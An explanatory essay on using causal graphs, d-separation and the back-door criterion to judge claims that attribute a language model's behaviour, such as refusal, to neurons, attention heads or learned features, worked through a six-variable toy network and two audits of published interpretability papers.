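# Causal graph criteria for attributing behaviour to internal components of neural networks

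## Causal graphs and how a neural network becomes one

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A typical finding attributes a behaviour, such as a language model's refusal to answer a dangerous question, to a component: a neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a feature that a second model has learned to pick out. This is a causal claim, and since the 1980s statisticians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when evidence supports such claims. Their main tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An analyst can apply two tests by inspecting the graph. D-separation identifies which variables must be independent given the values of certain others. The back-door criterion tests whether holding a given set of variables fixed turns a correlation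 into an estimate of an effect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-workers developed both tests for fields where experiments are often infeasible. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with a problem about oats. Farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms, but they insist on choosing which plots to treat. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured and which also affects this year's crop. Comparing treated with untreated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with the damage eelworms would have done anyway, and a larger sample does not separate them.

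A researcher who records a network's activations is in much the same position. Suppose a component is active whenever a model refuses and inactive otherwise. The component may cause the refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to point out another possibility, that earlier layers encode some other concept which affects both the component and the refusal. The recorded activations are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters in practice because changing the component's value should change the refusal if the component causes it, but may do nothing if the two only share a cause.

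Shared causes are common because every activation depends on the prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) could still tell positive from negative sentences with nontrivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment. The words of a sentence affect both the activations and the label, which is enough for the activations to predict the label.

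### The components in question

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one token position to a later one, and each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel.

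The residual stream is the running total that the layers share. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l, where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is what that layer's attention heads add, and m_l is what its neurons add. Since every layer adds to the same sum, a late layer can depend directly on the output of a much earlier one.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features plus a remainder. Joshi and colleagues give the usual training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. They note that several quite different sets of features can score about equally well on it. A learned feature is therefore a candidate for a node in a causal graph, but low training loss alone does not show that the original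 network computes with it.

### Equations with a direction

The geneticist Sewall Wright began combining equations with arrows in the 1920s. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains Wright's reason with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y. Wright would write y = βx + u, where u is everything else that affects the symptom. This equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom causes the disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram next to the equation, with an arrow from the disease to the symptom and none back. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than a drawn one, because it rules out a direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for an effect that may be small or zero.

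The modern version is the structural causal model, which Pearl assembled in the 1990s from Wright's path diagrams, the equation systems of econometrics and other earlier work. It has four ingredients:

- external variables (the literature calls them exogenous), whose values come from outside the model;
- internal, or endogenous, variables;
- one function for each internal variable, which computes its value from certain other variables, its parents;
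- a probability distribution over the external variables.

The functions determine the causal graph. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to it from each of its parents. A variable's children are the nodes its arrows point to, and its descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards. The graph cannot contain cycles. In Pearl's 1995 formulation, each function also takes its own random disturbance, independent of the others, and any outside factor that influences two or more variables must be included in the graph as a node.

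An intervention, written do(A := a), replaces the function that determines a variable A with the constant a. It removes the equation for A and substitutes a for A in the remaining equations, leaving them otherwise unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into A. Pearl credits the idea of wiping out equations to the economists Strotz and Wold, who proposed it in 1960. Pearl's 1995 paper uses the notation set(a) for what is now usually written do(a).

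The notation distinguishes two quantities that ordinary probability cannot. P(y | a) is the share of cases with outcome y among the cases where A happened to equal a. P(y | do(a)) is the share there would be if somebody forced A to equal a in every case. The causal question is about P(y | do(a)), while recordings supply P(y | a). Identification is the argument that the evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer to the causal question. It has to start from a causal assumption because, as Pearl insists, a joint distribution of variables does not determine how that distribution would change if someone intervened.

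### The forward pass as a structural causal model

In epidemiology the equations of a causal model have to be guessed, but those of a neural network are known, because a forward pass (one run of the network from prompt to output) is a series of functions, each applied to the results of earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues summarise the correspondence between a network and a causal model as "the compute graph is the causal graph". The prompt corresponds to the external variables, the activations and the output are the internal variables, and the network's weights and architecture determine the functions.

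*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a nearly minimal example, a network with two hidden layers: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are vectors of hidden activations, and Y is the output. Setting one neuron in H₂ to zero is an intervention in the sense above, because it replaces one coordinate of f₂ with a constant and leaves f₃ unchanged.

The graph of a transformer has no cycles because layers feed only later layers, and because language models usually mask their attention so that activations at a later token position are, in McGrath and colleagues' words, "never causal parents" of activations at an earlier one.

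An ordinary forward pass has no counterpart to the disturbances in Pearl's equations. The prompt and the intervention determine every activation, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. For networks that do contain noise, such as diffusion models, McGrath and colleagues add an external node for each source of it. A network alone is not a structural causal model, because it lacks a distribution over the external variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore defines the model as the network plus a distribution of prompts that represents the behaviour of interest. The average effect of a component can differ between one set of prompts and another. The absence of noise also makes it harder to test a graph against data, because some variables are exact functions of others.

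The graph of a network is different from a graph of the world its prompts describe, though the two are easy to confuse. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. Status affects education in the world, but a plain feedforward network has no arrow from the status input to the education input. Both are set from outside the network, so changing one does not change the other. (They also build networks that do have such arrows.) The inputs may still be correlated across the data, because the world correlates them. Treating the entire prompt as a single external node X, as Asiaee does, avoids assuming that the inputs are independent, but it makes X an ancestor of every component and so a possible shared cause of any two of them.

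McGrath and colleagues observe that a researcher studying a neural network knows every parameter, can read every variable and can intervene as often as needed, but that the variables number in the millions or more and have no obvious meaning. They describe this as almost the reverse of the usual situation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, which nobody can measure or manipulate with comparable precision.

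With this much access to a network, researchers should often set the component and observe the result instead of applying criteria to recorded data. But interventions have their own problems, and using recordings can take less work. Joshi and colleagues note that perturbing many neurons takes many experiments, and that people may have to label the outputs afterwards. A graph is also useful to researchers who do intervene, because the certainty about the network's equations applies to neurons and weights. Once a researcher groups neurons into layers or replaces them with learned features, the smaller graph over the new nodes rests on assumptions again.

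### A network with six variables

A toy network is small enough to check every claim against its equations. It has three external variables, U, V and W, which it reads from the prompt. Each is 0 or 1 with probability one half, independently of the other two. There are two components and an output:

- A = U + V
- B = 2U + W
- Y = A + 3B

The graph has six nodes and six arrows. A is the component under study, B is a second component, and Y is a refusal score, with higher scores meaning firmer refusal. The other three nodes, U, V and W, are bits. U and V each have an arrow into A, U and W each have an arrow into B, and A and B each have an arrow into Y. U is the only bit with arrows into both components.

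Eight kinds of prompt are possible, all equally likely.

| U | V | W | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The last two rows show the difference between seeing and setting. A researcher who sees A = 2 can conclude that U = 1 and V = 1, since no other prompt produces that value. Setting A to 2 reveals nothing about the prompt, because the intervention removes the arrows from U and V into A and leaves both bits as random as before.

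The refusal score is high in the rows where A is high. Part of this association comes from the arrow A → Y, and part arises because U = 1 raises A and separately raises B, and Y depends heavily on B. Telling these contributions apart requires a rule for tracing association through a graph.

### Paths, and what blocks them

A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Association, unlike causal influence, can travel against an arrow. For example, a symptom is evidence of the disease that produced it. How a node in the middle of a path affects association along it depends on how the arrows meet there. They can meet in three ways, all of which occur in the toy network.

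In a chain, such as U → B → Y, the arrows all point in the same direction. Variation in U reaches Y through B, so U and Y are associated along this path. Among cases with the same value of B, the path no longer associates U with Y.

In a fork, both arrows leave the middle node, as in A ← U → B. Components A and B are associated because both depend on U, although neither affects the other. Among prompts with the same U, the association disappears because A then varies only with V and B only with W, and V and W are independent bits.

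In a collider, both arrows enter the middle node, as in U → A ← V. U and V are independent and the path between them is blocked, but conditioning on A opens it, the reverse of what happens in a chain or fork. Among prompts with A = 1, exactly one of U and V equals 1, so knowing V reveals U. Selecting on a common effect has created an association between two independent causes, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Pearl illustrates it with two coins tossed independently. If a truthful witness reports that at least one came up tails, then learning that the first shows heads makes it certain that the second shows tails. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider can have the same effect, since the descendant carries information about the collider.

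D-separation combines these cases into one rule. A set of nodes Z blocks a path if at least one of two conditions holds:

- some node on the path that is not a collider there belongs to Z;
- some collider on the path is outside Z, and so are all of its descendants.

If a set of variables Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z. Whether a node is a collider depends on the path. For example, B is a chain node on U → B → Y but a collider on U → B ← W.

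Pearl traces the criterion, d-separation, to a 1988 book. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013), the online reissue of a 1988 conference paper by Geiger and Pearl, credits Thomas Verma with proving in 1986 that every independence read off the graph using d-separation holds in any distribution the model can generate. The same paper shows that d-separation identifies every independence the graph guarantees. But two variables that the graph does not d-separate may still happen to be independent in the data. Graph faithfulness is the assumption that this never happens, and it is shaky for a network whose nodes are exact functions of each other.

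A second procedure, which Pearl credits to Lauritzen and colleagues (1990), gives the same results and is easier to run on a large graph. It keeps only the two variables of interest, the nodes in Z, and all their ancestors. It then joins any two nodes that share a child, turns every arrow into a plain line, and deletes the nodes in Z. If no path remains between the two variables, Z d-separates them.

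### The back-door criterion

The effect of A on Y travels along directed paths, those that leave A and follow the arrows to Y. All other association between them has to enter through a path that begins with an arrow into A, and such a path is a back-door path. To isolate the effect, one needs a set of variables that blocks the back-door paths and leaves the directed paths untouched. Pearl introduced the test for this under its present name in 1993, and the 1995 paper by Pearl states it in two conditions. A set Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of A on Y if

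- no node in Z is a descendant of A, and
- Z blocks every path between A and Y that contains an arrow into A.

In the most common case, the ban on descendants keeps the analyst from blocking the effect they want to measure. If A affects Y only through a later component M, holding M fixed would lead the analyst to conclude wrongly that A does nothing.

When Z passes, the effect is identifiable and equals

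P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z),

where Σ_z means adding up over all values z of the variables in Z. This is the adjustment formula, and Z is the adjustment set. In words: split the recorded cases into groups that agree on Z, find how Y is distributed among the cases with A = a in each group, and average over the groups in proportion to their size.

Two steps show why it works. By the rules of probability,

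P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)).

No node in Z is a descendant of A, so setting A cannot change the distribution of Z, and P(z | do(a)) = P(z). Z also blocks every back-door path, so among cases with the same value of Z, any remaining association between A and Y is due to A's effect on Y, and P(y | do(a), z) = P(y | a, z). Ordinary conditioning gives P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a), which differs from the expression for P(y | do(a)) only in its weights. It weights each group by P(z | a), the group's frequency among cases with A = a, instead of P(z), and this lets a shared cause of A and Y affect the result.

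The formula depends on the graph, not on the particular functions. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) defines adjustment so that the equation must hold in every model with the given graph. A researcher can therefore apply the formula without knowing how strongly U affects A or whether the dependence is linear. However, the recordings must include each value of Z together with A = a, a requirement called overlap. The toy network does not fully meet this requirement, since A never equals 2 when U is 0.

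Colliders make the choice of Z less obvious than it sounds. In one of the diagrams in Pearl's survey, a background factor Z₃ affects both the treatment and the outcome, so an analyst would naturally hold it fixed. But Z₃ has two causes of its own. One of them, Z₁, also affects the treatment by way of a variable W₁, and the other, Z₂, also affects the outcome by way of W₂. Holding Z₃ fixed closes the path treatment ← Z₃ → outcome. It also opens the longer path

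treatment ← W₁ ← Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂ → W₂ → outcome,

on which Z₃ is a collider. Z₃ alone is therefore not enough. Adding Z₁ or W₁ or W₂ to it repairs the damage. The case is not exotic for neural networks, where almost every activation has many parents and is a collider on a great many paths. It follows that recording everything upstream and throwing it all into a regression is not automatically the cautious choice.

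Any set that passes Pearl's criterion is valid for adjustment, but *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) notes that some valid sets fail it and presents a more permissive test. For example, if the toy network had another component that depended on A and that nothing later used, adjusting for it alongside U would violate the first condition, because it is a descendant of A, but would do no harm in principle. This matters little for the effect of a single variable, because any valid set that fails Pearl's test contains a smaller one that passes it.

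### The one back-door path in the toy network

A has three neighbours in the graph: U, V and Y. Starting from A, a path can go straight to Y, which is the directed path A → Y. It can go back to V, where it ends, since V has no other arrow. Or it can go back to U, and from there the only way on is to B. From B it can continue to W, another dead end, or to Y. So there is exactly one back-door path:

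A ← U → B → Y.

On the back-door path, U is at a fork and B is in a chain. Neither is a collider, so the path is open when nothing is held fixed, and the empty set fails the back-door criterion. Adjusting for either U or B blocks the path. The only descendant of A is Y, so U and B also meet the criterion's first condition, and either one alone satisfies the whole criterion.

The line-drawing procedure confirms this. Removing the arrow A → Y first leaves only back-door connections between A and Y. A line is then added between U and V because they share the child A, and another between U and W because they share the child B. Deleting U splits the drawing into two pieces, one with A and V, the other with B, W and Y. Deleting B instead leaves Y with no connections. Deleting V and W, however, leaves the path from A through U and B to Y intact.

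For U the result also follows by direct calculation. The graph allows one to write the joint distribution of all six variables as a product with one factor for each:

P(u) P(v) P(w) P(a | u, v) P(b | u, w) P(y | a, b).

Setting A removes the factor P(a | u, v) and leaves the other five alone. Adding up over v and w then gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(u) Σ_b P(b | u) P(y | a, b).

Once U is fixed, B no longer depends on A, so the inner sum equals P(y | a, u) wherever a and u occur together. This gives the adjustment formula with U as the adjustment set.

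Of the sixteen subsets of U, V, W and B, the twelve that include U, B or both satisfy the criterion. One of these is {U, V}, the parents of A. Pearl shows that adjusting for a variable's parents is always sufficient when the graph has no hidden shared causes. But A is the sum of U and V, so holding both fixed also fixes A and leaves nothing to compare. This makes the set useless in practice, even though it satisfies the criterion. The problem is rare in field trials but routine in a network whose components are exact functions of their parents.

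## Stating the claim and choosing the nodes

Anyone who wants to apply the back-door criterion needs a graph and a question precise enough to have a number as its answer. "This feature drives refusal" provides neither. Statisticians call the number an estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. To arrive at one, a researcher has to settle four things:

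- which component, including its layer and token position;
- which measure of the behaviour, such as the share of prompts refused or a score that precedes the decision;
- which prompts, and how much weight each one gets;
- which values of the component to compare.

The most common estimand in interpretability is the indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, define it for a prompt x as

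m(x) − m(x, do(A := a′)).

Here m is any numerical measure of the behaviour, m(x) is its value on a normal run with prompt x, and m(x, do(A := a′)) is its value on the same prompt when the researcher sets component A to a′.

In the toy network, each of the four choices changes the answer. Suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal score Y = A + 3B is at least 7. Setting A does not change B, and B takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often.

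| Intervention | Average score | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| do(A := 0) | 4.5 | 1/4 |
| do(A := 1) | 5.5 | 1/2 |
| do(A := 2) | 6.5 | 1/2 |

Raising A from 1 to 2 adds a point to every score but changes no decision, so whether A "drives refusal" over that range depends on whether we measure scores or decisions. A's effect also depends on the prompts. When U = 0, B is at most 1 and the model complies whatever the value of A. When U = 1, raising A from 0 to 1 increases the refusal rate from 50% to 100%.

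The effect attributed to A also depends on the comparison value. Without any intervention, the average score is 5.5. Setting A to 0 lowers the score by a point, while setting A to its average of 1 leaves it at 5.5, which could make A seem to have no effect. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison value strongly affects which components look influential. A complete version of the claim would be that setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the share of refusals from one quarter to one half over the eight kinds of prompt, weighted equally.

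### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first two, association and intervention, correspond to P(y | a) and P(y | do(a)). The third, counterfactuals, concerns how a single case that has already occurred would have turned out had one variable been different. Evidence at one level is not enough to answer a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal. Their counterfactual case is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

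| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does setting these activations change refusal? | Setting them changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the result extends to new jailbreaks |
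| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have produced a refusal? | On this forward pass, that change would have produced one | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Association and intervention can give very different results, as in a case Joshi and colleagues recount about the language model BERT. A simple probe could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, and many concluded that BERT used this information. When other researchers removed the information the probe relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently had little need of the part of speech for that task.

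The toy network has a similar gap. In the recordings, the model refuses every prompt with A = 2 and none with A = 0. Setting A to 2 gives a refusal rate of one half, and setting it to 0 gives a rate of one quarter.

An average effect also does not determine what happens in individual cases. On the prompt U = 1, V = 0, W = 0, the network has A = 1 and Y = 7, so it narrowly refuses, and with A = 0 it would have complied. On U = 1, V = 0, W = 1, it has A = 1 and Y = 10, and with A = 0 it would still have refused. Pearl's method for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps. The analyst infers the external variables from what happened (abduction), changes the variable in question (action), and recomputes the outcome with the external variables held fixed (prediction). Here, a score of 7 is enough for abduction because only one of the eight prompts produces it. If the analyst knew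 only that A was 1 and that the network refused, two prompts would remain possible, and they give different answers.

Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching, which gives a component the value it had on another prompt, performs only the action step and so stays at the intervention level. This seems too strict for an ordinary forward pass. The saved prompt contains all the external variables, so rerunning it with one activation changed gives the exact answer to the counterfactual question about that activation. Questions about a concept are harder, such as whether the model would have refused had it not interpreted the request as fiction, because someone has to decide which activations make up the concept and what else stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

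Even a clean intervention on one component does not rule out that other components could produce the same change in behaviour, so "a component that can control refusal" is a safer description than "the refusal mechanism".

### What to use as a node

Mueller and colleagues compare kinds of node by how fine-grained they are, whether all the relevant influence must pass through them, and whether they belong to the network or come from a separately trained model, but no kind does well on all three criteria.

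Whole layers are the coarsest option. In the 2024 preprint of their survey, Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with them because they are few enough for even slow methods to cover them all. But a layer's output mixes many features with different roles. Merging A and B of the toy network into one node L = (A, B) leaves the graph U, V, W → L → Y, which has no back-door path from L to Y. We can therefore estimate the effect of L from recordings alone, at least for the values that occur. But this answers an easier question, since the merged graph can no longer represent a claim about A.

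Neurons are at the other end of the scale. A researcher can list them all and intervene on each without training anything extra. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as capitalised words and animal names. A concept may also spread over many neurons. Studying groups helps with this, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, too many to search, and each group may still mix several concepts.

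Attention heads are far fewer than neurons, and they are natural nodes for claims about how a model combines information from different words. But a head outputs a vector rather than a single number, and it usually has several functions, so the claim "this head drives refusal" may be true of only part of its output. Mueller and colleagues also note that other heads can compensate when a researcher removes one.

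Learned features, which come from sparse autoencoders and similar models, are nodes meant to correspond to one concept each. A transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, approximates what a layer's feedforward block (its MLP) does to its input, so its features represent part of that computation. Both kinds of feature are often easier to label than neurons, but they depend on a second training run, separate from the model's own. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. An autoencoder may also merge features that tend to occur together. A researcher who attributes refusal to "the harmfulness feature" might therefore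 have found a different node, with a different effect, by using another autoencoder.

Learned features also never reconstruct an activation perfectly. An error node holds the difference, so the features and the error add up exactly to the original activation. Without this node, the graph describes an approximation of the network and omits any causes that the features miss. Even with the node, a learned feature is at first only a readout, because the original network never computes it. The feature starts to affect later layers when the researcher replaces the activation with the sum of features and error and runs the rest of the network from there.

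Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether learned features are worth this trouble. They gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", where it should prefer "are" to "is". For each kind of node, they kept the highest-scoring ones, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. An MLP computes a large set of hidden units and then projects them back to the size of the residual stream. Some researchers use "neuron" for a hidden unit and others for a coordinate of the MLP's output. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better scoring method, about 200 hidden units reproduced nearly all of the preference, roughly matching the autoencoder features without needing an error node.

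This is good evidence for trying neurons before training an autoencoder, though it comes mostly from simple sentence templates. The neuron circuits were still not easy to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 relevant neurons and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups and changed the activity of each group in turn. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing the group labelled "state" did not, so a plausible label doesn't guarantee that a node of any kind has a causal role.

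### When a small graph can stand for the whole network

Nobody can draw or read a graph with millions of nodes, so researchers work with a smaller one. The theory of causal abstraction gives a condition under which the smaller graph is still true of the network. In the basic version in *Causal Abstraction*, each variable of the small model corresponds to its own group of variables in the network, and a rule translates the group's values into values of that variable. The small model is a faithful simplification if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the small model. This must hold for every intervention that the small model can describe, which is a much stronger requirement than agreement on ordinary runs.

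Three operations produce such simplifications: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. In the toy network, some values can be merged if the behaviour is the decision to refuse. Whether A is 1 or 2 never affects the decision, so both can count as "on". B = 0 and B = 1 always lead to compliance, so both can count as "low". The small model then refuses if B is 3, or if B is 2 and A is on. It gives the right decision for every setting of A and B. The simplification fails if the behaviour is the refusal score instead, because moving A from 1 to 2 adds a point to the score.

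Merging variables can cause a problem that does not show up in recordings. Suppose a researcher uses the sum S = A + B as a node, perhaps because an auxiliary model learned that direction. In the recordings, S equals 3 only on prompts where A = 1 and B = 2, and the refusal score is 7. But an intervention could also set S to 3 with A = 0 and B = 3, which gives a score of 9, or with A = 2 and B = 1, which gives 5. The effect of setting S to 3 therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies how to set it.

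Learned features raise a further problem because one neuron may contribute to many features, so the neurons do not divide into separate groups. *Causal Abstraction* proposes first changing coordinates, so that the same activations are described by new variables and the feature has its own variable, and then intervening on the new variables. The change must be reversible so that no information is lost.

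Merging can also create cycles. If one node combines a neuron from layer 1 with a neuron from layer 3, and another node is in layer 2, arrows may run between the two nodes in both directions. The back-door criterion does not apply to such a graph, even though the underlying network has no cycles. Merging only components from the same layer avoids this.

In practice, a simplified model of a network is only approximate. Researchers commonly grade it by swapping activations between prompts and counting how often it predicts the network's output. Lin and Liu caution that a high score can be spurious if an optimiser found the correspondence between model and network by searching through many candidates.

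### Which arrows the architecture permits

*Causal Abstraction* also gives an exact test for drawing an arrow from A to Y. A is a parent of Y if there is at least one way of fixing all the other variables such that changing A changes Y. Leaving out the arrow is therefore a claim that changing A never changes Y, whatever values the other variables are fixed at.

Many of these claims follow from a transformer's architecture. All the heads in a layer read the same earlier state of the residual stream, and none reads another's output, so there are no arrows between them. There are also no arrows between the hidden units of one MLP. If two heads or two hidden units in the same layer are correlated in the recordings, the correlation comes from something earlier, as it does for A and B in the toy network.

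In many transformers, arrows can run from attention heads to MLP neurons in the same layer, because the MLP reads the residual stream after the heads have added to it. This isn't possible in designs that run the heads and the MLP in parallel.

Arrows also never run from later layers to earlier ones. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, which is necessary because its value and effect can differ between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time, so a neuron can influence a later position only through an attention head in a higher layer. If the heads are nodes, no arrow should directly connect neurons at different positions; otherwise, the graph needs those arrows to represent what the heads do.

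The residual stream permits a great many arrows. Substituting its equation, z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l, into itself layer by layer gives

z_l = z_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l),

where z_0 is the embedded prompt and a_i and m_i are again what the attention heads and the MLP of layer i add. Every component's output remains as a term in the sum that all later components read. Each component can therefore affect every later one directly, and also the final output. Take a 12-layer transformer with one attention node and one MLP node per layer, arranged in sequence. A simple chain through these 24 nodes would have 23 arrows, but the architecture permits 24 × 23 / 2 = 276.

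Earlier components can influence later ones without going through any given head or MLP. Only the whole residual stream at a given layer, across all token positions, is a bottleneck. Any earlier component may be a shared cause of the component under study and the behaviour, because it can affect the output directly as well as through that component.

Published circuit diagrams contain far fewer arrows, because interpretability researchers usually draw an arrow only where they have found a substantial effect. Mueller and colleagues write that an edge between two neurons indicates "significant counterfactual influence". A missing arrow then means that the effect was small on the tested prompts. D-separation treats a missing arrow as no direct effect at all, so an independence read off a pruned circuit may not hold in the network. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons, which allow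 up to half a million arrows, and kept about 100,000 of those arrows. The resulting circuit retained a little over 80% of the behaviour, so some of the rest may well have depended on the dropped arrows.

A single wrong omission can spoil an analysis. If a researcher leaves the arrow U → B out of the toy network's graph, the only back-door path disappears from the drawing and no adjustment seems necessary. They would then read the recorded refusal rates of 0% at A = 0 and 100% at A = 2 as effects of A, when the true figures are 25% and 50%.

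An unnecessary arrow is usually less harmful than a missing one. It may force the researcher to adjust for more variables, which leaves less variation in the component to learn from, but it does not introduce a false assumption. A cautious researcher therefore starts with every arrow that the architecture permits and deletes one only for a stated reason. Algorithms can also learn the graph from recorded activations, but their assumptions are doubtful here because the dependencies between activations are exact.

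### Two audits of published claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined how well the wording of interpretability papers matches their evidence. They extracted 186 claims from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 and recorded the level of the method and the level of the language for each claim. For the methods, they classed probing as association and patching as intervention. For the language, they classed "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and the definite article in "the circuit" as counterfactual.

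Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 (46.5%) had wording that matched the method, 76 (41.1%) went one level too far and 23 (12.4%) went two levels too far. In total, 53.5% went too far (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the reason, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere.

These numbers are uncertain. The sample was neither random nor formally stratified, and Joshi and colleagues have not published the list of papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, with human oversight. When seven models repeated the work from fixed instructions, they found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 finding them in 42% this time. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues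 had set in advance. Reclassifying claims whose gap depended only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb lowered the overall rate to 47.0%.

The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its annotation rules treat the word as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for authors at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing study that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap under the rules and none under the checklist. The result supports little beyond Joshi and colleagues' own interpretation, which is that it measures how easily readers could be misled and does not show the underlying findings to be wrong.

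Lin and Liu instead checked whether authors state the assumptions that connect their experiments to their causal conclusions. They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and a single coder assessed them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. The coder judged that none contained a test that could refute such an assumption, though three offered partial sensitivity analysis.

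Five of the ten papers fully committed what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means reporting a good score on some measure as if it established the causal claim. Three more did so partially. For example, patching a head may change the output a great deal, but the size of the effect does not rule out that the change travelled through a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. The other two papers kept the measure separate from the assumption, and both were primarily critiques of interpretability methods.

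Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated assumptions section, and found substitution in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how one resolves their disagreements. This extension adds little evidence. An abstract is very unlikely to reveal whether the main text has an assumptions section, so finding none was close to inevitable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 for substitution and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding scheme would have the same effect. The ten papers examined in more depth are better evidence. Lin and Liu picked them deliberately, so these papers show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is.

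### A checklist for causal claims

Lin and Liu propose a norm modelled on econometrics, where authors normally state at the outset what would have to be true for their estimate to be causal. It asks authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy there as well.
3. Include a numbered list of identification assumptions in the main text, saying for each what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
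4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results change if it is violated, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

In the toy network, the strategy might be back-door adjustment for U. This would assume, among other things, that U is the only shared cause of A and the refusal score, and that A has no effect on B. Adjusting for B instead of U would be a useful check, because the graph implies that both adjustments give the same estimate wherever the recordings contain the necessary cases. If A and the refusal score had another shared cause, the estimate would combine its influence with that of A.

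The list omits the prompts and the comparison value, although both can change the answer. Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers some of this. Authors using it state the estimand, the alternative explanations they have not ruled out, and the models and tasks to which the result applies "and not beyond". Using both lists works better than using either alone.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. It is unclear whether reviewers could do this, because the two coders often disagreed about what counts as disclosing an assumption.

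### The objection that useful results are enough

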